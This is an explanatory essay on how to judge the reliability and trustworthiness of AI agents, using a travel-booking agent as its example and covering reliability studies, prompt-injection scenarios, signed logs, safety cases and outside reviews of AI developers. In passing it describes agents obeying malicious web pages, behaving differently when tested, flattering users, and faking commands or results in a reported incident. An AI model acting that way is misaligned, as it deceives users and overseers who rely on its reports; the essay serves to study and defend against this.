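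In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a graph with a 50% success bar doesn't measure reliable performance at all. He was responding to the alarm in May 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, which did so well that METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus points out that the same tasks would still have been hard enough to measure the model at 80% or 95% success. He is right that the headline number doesn't measure reliability, although METR publishes the 80% figure alongside it.

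The gap seems wider on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

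A success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails, which matters because predictable failures are easier to plan around than random ones. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how consistent and predictable agents are. The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for handling customer requests such as changing an airline booking. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

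One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure deliberately excludes capability.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same job. Most of the agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone phrased the same request differently. A traveller has no reason to think that "cancel my hotel" and "I won't need the room" are different instructions.

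The models did get better at stating how confident they were. An agent that is 80% sure of each booking should get 80% of them right, and the newer models came closer to this. But an agent that gets 80% of its bookings right could meet this standard by saying "80%" every time, which wouldn't help the traveller decide which bookings to check. To help with that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. On the general tasks, the models had not noticeably improved at this, and some of the most recent ones were worse.

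Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and fails catastrophically in the other 1%. Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An AI model judged these violations and may have made mistakes. The newest systems tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since surpassed.

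The study does not cover attacks, and the researchers warn that an agent can score well while "pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". For example, a travel-booking agent that always books the same partner hotel, however the traveller words her request, would get a perfect score for consistency.

How often an agent fails also matters less if some of its failures do much more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents commonly fail this way, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. An agent that wastes 10 euros on one booking in 20 costs its user an average of 50 cents per booking, while one that causes a 20,000-euro identity theft once in 1,000 bookings costs an average of 20 euros per booking. To rule out that rate of identity theft, the provider would need 3,000 bookings without one. The review adds that the ranking of agents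 can change with the sample of tasks or the choice of judge, so a small lead in a published table is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### Testing the whole system in the situations it will meet

In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi and colleagues argue that choosing which situations to test, such as the bookings in this trial, is now a bigger obstacle than choosing the measurements. They define an agent's trustworthiness on each property as its average score across the situations it will meet in use, weighted by how often they occur. Testers can also give extra weight to situations where failure would be serious. Two invented travel agents show how much the weights matter.

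| Situation | Share of bookings | Cost of a failure | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 90% | €100 | 1% | 4% |
| Cancelled flight or full hotel | 9% | €100 | 10% | 10% |
| Malicious web page | 1% | €5,000 | 80% | 5% |
| All bookings | | | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Average loss per booking | | | €41.80 | €7.00 |

Agent A fails less often but costs its users six times as much. Anyone judging from a trial of only ordinary trips would have readily chosen Agent A.

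The 1% figure is the weak point in this scheme, because thieves who learn that agent A obeys four in five malicious pages will write more of them. A cautious tester would therefore try several values for it.

Results from Qi and colleagues are also a good reason to test the whole deployed system instead of the model alone. They repeated their 100 scenarios after giving the 13 systems two protections: a marker that labels retrieved text as untrusted data and a confirmation step before risky actions. All 13 improved. The severity-weighted failure score, where 1 means failing every scenario, fell from 0.481 to 0 for gpt-oss-120B but only from 0.462 to 0.443 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B improved so little mostly because its failures came from users asking directly for something forbidden, which labeling retrieved text does nothing to prevent. Testing either model alone would not have shown which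 failures these protections could prevent.

The perfect score is limited evidence. The smallest category had only 14 scenarios, too few to rule out a failure rate of about 19% even with no failures. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and ran them on invented data, so the trial did not sample real use. Their confirmation step blocked the risky action, whereas a real one asks a person, who may well approve it.

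### Why good manners are weak evidence

No trial covers every situation, so people usually judge character as well. An employer, for example, considers how a new assistant answers questions, whether he admits mistakes and whether he seems uneasy when he talks about his last job.

There is a strong argument against judging AI agents by how honest and competent they seem. Many people get nervous when they lie, and others are fairly good at noticing, perhaps because both tendencies evolved together. Nervousness is informative because it is hard to fake or hide. Developers train AI models on human writing and then on human ratings of their answers, so a model learns to produce whatever people take for honesty and competence, and it has no involuntary nervousness that would reveal a lie. Models also tend to flatter their users and leave out unwelcome facts, which suggests that training for approval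 can reward appearing trustworthy more than being trustworthy.

The same argument applies to competence. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably do a lot of legal work that wasn't on it, because people who know the examined material usually know the rest. An AI model that passes may have a very different pattern of gaps. Image-recognition systems offer a striking example, since a change to a picture that nobody can see may lead the system to label it as something else entirely. It had apparently been relying on features that no person would use. (It is debatable whether this reflects alien concepts or just a different kind of eyesight, which engineers might find easier to correct.)

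The usual signs of trustworthiness can mislead us about people as well as AI agents, as con artists show. Agents are easier to study in some ways. A tester can put an agent through the same situation a thousand times, which she can't do with a job applicant, and researchers can examine the computations behind each answer, even if they struggle to interpret them. These are reasons to test and study agents, but they don't give a user reason to feel reassured when an agent apologises nicely.

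If neither tests nor manner can prove that an agent has good values, one response is to stop asking for that proof and ask instead under what conditions people can safely delegate a task. Scientists constantly depend on results that they have no time to replicate. They can do so partly because others may examine the methods, dispute the conclusions and hold the researchers responsible. The proposal was originally about AI agents that would evaluate other AI models, but its conditions also make sense for booking travel:

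- **The agent can use discretion.** Told to find "the cheapest sensible connection", it can decide whether 50 minutes is enough time to change planes in Madrid.
- **It handles unusual cases predictably.** If it asks the traveller about one risky connection, it asks about the next one like it.
- **People can find its errors and correct them.** She can see which connections it rejected, and the provider can change how it chooses.

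This is a more realistic standard than proof of good values, but someone still has to test whether the agent is predictable and correctable. An agent that behaves differently when it detects a test fails the last condition, because it conceals the errors that people would need to correct.

The last condition also doesn't specify who corrects the agent. This matters because a provider that can adjust its agent at will can make it favour partner hotels.

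### What identity checks and signed logs can show

When the travel agent contacts a Lisbon hotel, the hotel wants to know whose agent it is. People prove who they are with a fingerprint, a device or a password, all of which trace back to one body that nobody can copy. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that AI agents have nothing equivalent. Engineers mostly treat an agent like any other running program and issue it a digital certificate. An agent can also present a signed description of itself, which lets the hotel confirm who published the description and that nobody has altered it since.

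A certificate exposes an impostor, but a genuine agent with a valid certificate can still make false statements. *AgentDID* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who presents a fake agent from one who takes over a real agent and has it misreport its abilities or what it is currently doing. Because the hijacked agent's certificate remains valid, the paper proposes verifying the agent's reports about its own state separately.

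In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif separates three questions: which agent performed an action, whether it had permission, and whether outsiders can verify the evidence. The draft is one person's proposal and not a standard, but it is right to separate these questions. If an agent books four nights when the traveller asked for three, the hotel may know exactly which agent sent the request and still not know that the fourth night was unauthorised.

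Logs can help settle disputes about what an agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each party sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that reveals any later alteration. The paper notes that a signature commits the signer to that version of events but doesn't prove that the action took place.

| Evidence | What the hotel or traveller learns | What remains unknown |
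|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | The request came from this provider's agent | Whether someone has hijacked it |
| Signed permission | The traveller allowed bookings up to 900 euros | Whether she would have wanted this one |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the entries after they were written | Whether they were true, or complete |
| Entry signed by the provider | The provider can't later deny having made this claim | Whether the claim is true |

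Commitment is still useful. If the provider signs an entry for three nights and the hotel signs one for four, an investigator knows that at least one record is wrong and who signed each. If the provider signs a false reason for choosing the partner hotel and somebody finds the commission, the signed entry is evidence against the provider. But tamper checks can't detect an entry that was never made, so a passport scan sent without one may leave no trace.

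In the Hugging Face incident, some agents faked commands or their results, which shows that logs may be unreliable if agents can influence them. Investigators still learned most of what they know from transcripts, so noze's company blog post *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* goes a little far in heading a section "The transcript is not evidence". A transcript is much better evidence if a separate system that the agent can't write to has recorded the same actions.

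### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case organises evidence from trials, scenario tests and logs into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The travel agent's provider might claim, for example, that the agent won't send a passport scan to anyone the traveller hasn't approved. It would argue that the file opens only with her fingerprint, that the agent can't keep a copy, and that the recipient's address comes from her approval and not from a web page. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step. If the agent can take a screenshot while the file is open, the argument fails, no matter how many tests the agent has passed.

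The most public tests of such arguments in 2025 and 2026 concerned a different subject, the risk reports that large AI developers write about their own models. METR (2025) reviewed an early report from Anthropic and found its evidence reasonably complete and its redactions justified on balance. A later, harsher review, METR (2026), concluded that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the risks of AI speeding up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section drew on an internal staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

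A safety case is useful because it sets out the argument for reviewers to read. The survey results could be accurate and the argument still unsound, and only someone who read the argument would notice. But readers outside Anthropic could check METR's review only in part. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR's reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

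In November 2026, METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to depend on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

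| METR's review | What the reviewers saw | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early risk report, 2025 | The evidence behind the report | Most of the argument; METR judged the redactions justified on balance |
| Part of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Unpublished evidence and answers to questions | METR's criticisms, but not all the evidence |
| Misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning | According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), everything important to its conclusions, except where noted |
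| Anthropic's rate of progress, autumn 2026 | Internal results, training data and staff interviews | The conclusions, with most of the key evidence removed |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The second reason is serious, but it also fits the company's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the decision to redact.

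Even a redacted review can reveal something that the company's own account didn't. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR had also read the private version. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it free access to their models. METR therefore has little financial reason to be lenient, but it does need the companies to keep granting it access.

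Embedded evaluators are meant to have closer and more lasting access because they work inside the company instead of visiting for a single study. Anthropic has committed to admitting them as part of its proposal to slow the pace of AI development. McCandlish describes this commitment as separate from METR's study, which he cites to illustrate why such evaluators are a good idea. More access should make it harder to stage good behaviour for a test, since an evaluator can watch an agent doing ordinary work. The public benefits only if the evaluators may also publish findings that the company would rather keep private.

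The traveller is a further step removed, because the provider of her booking agent may be a small company that rents its model from one of these developers. An evaluator at the developer's office could learn a lot about the model's behaviour without seeing the contract under which the booking company earns 108 euros for each stay at the partner hotel.
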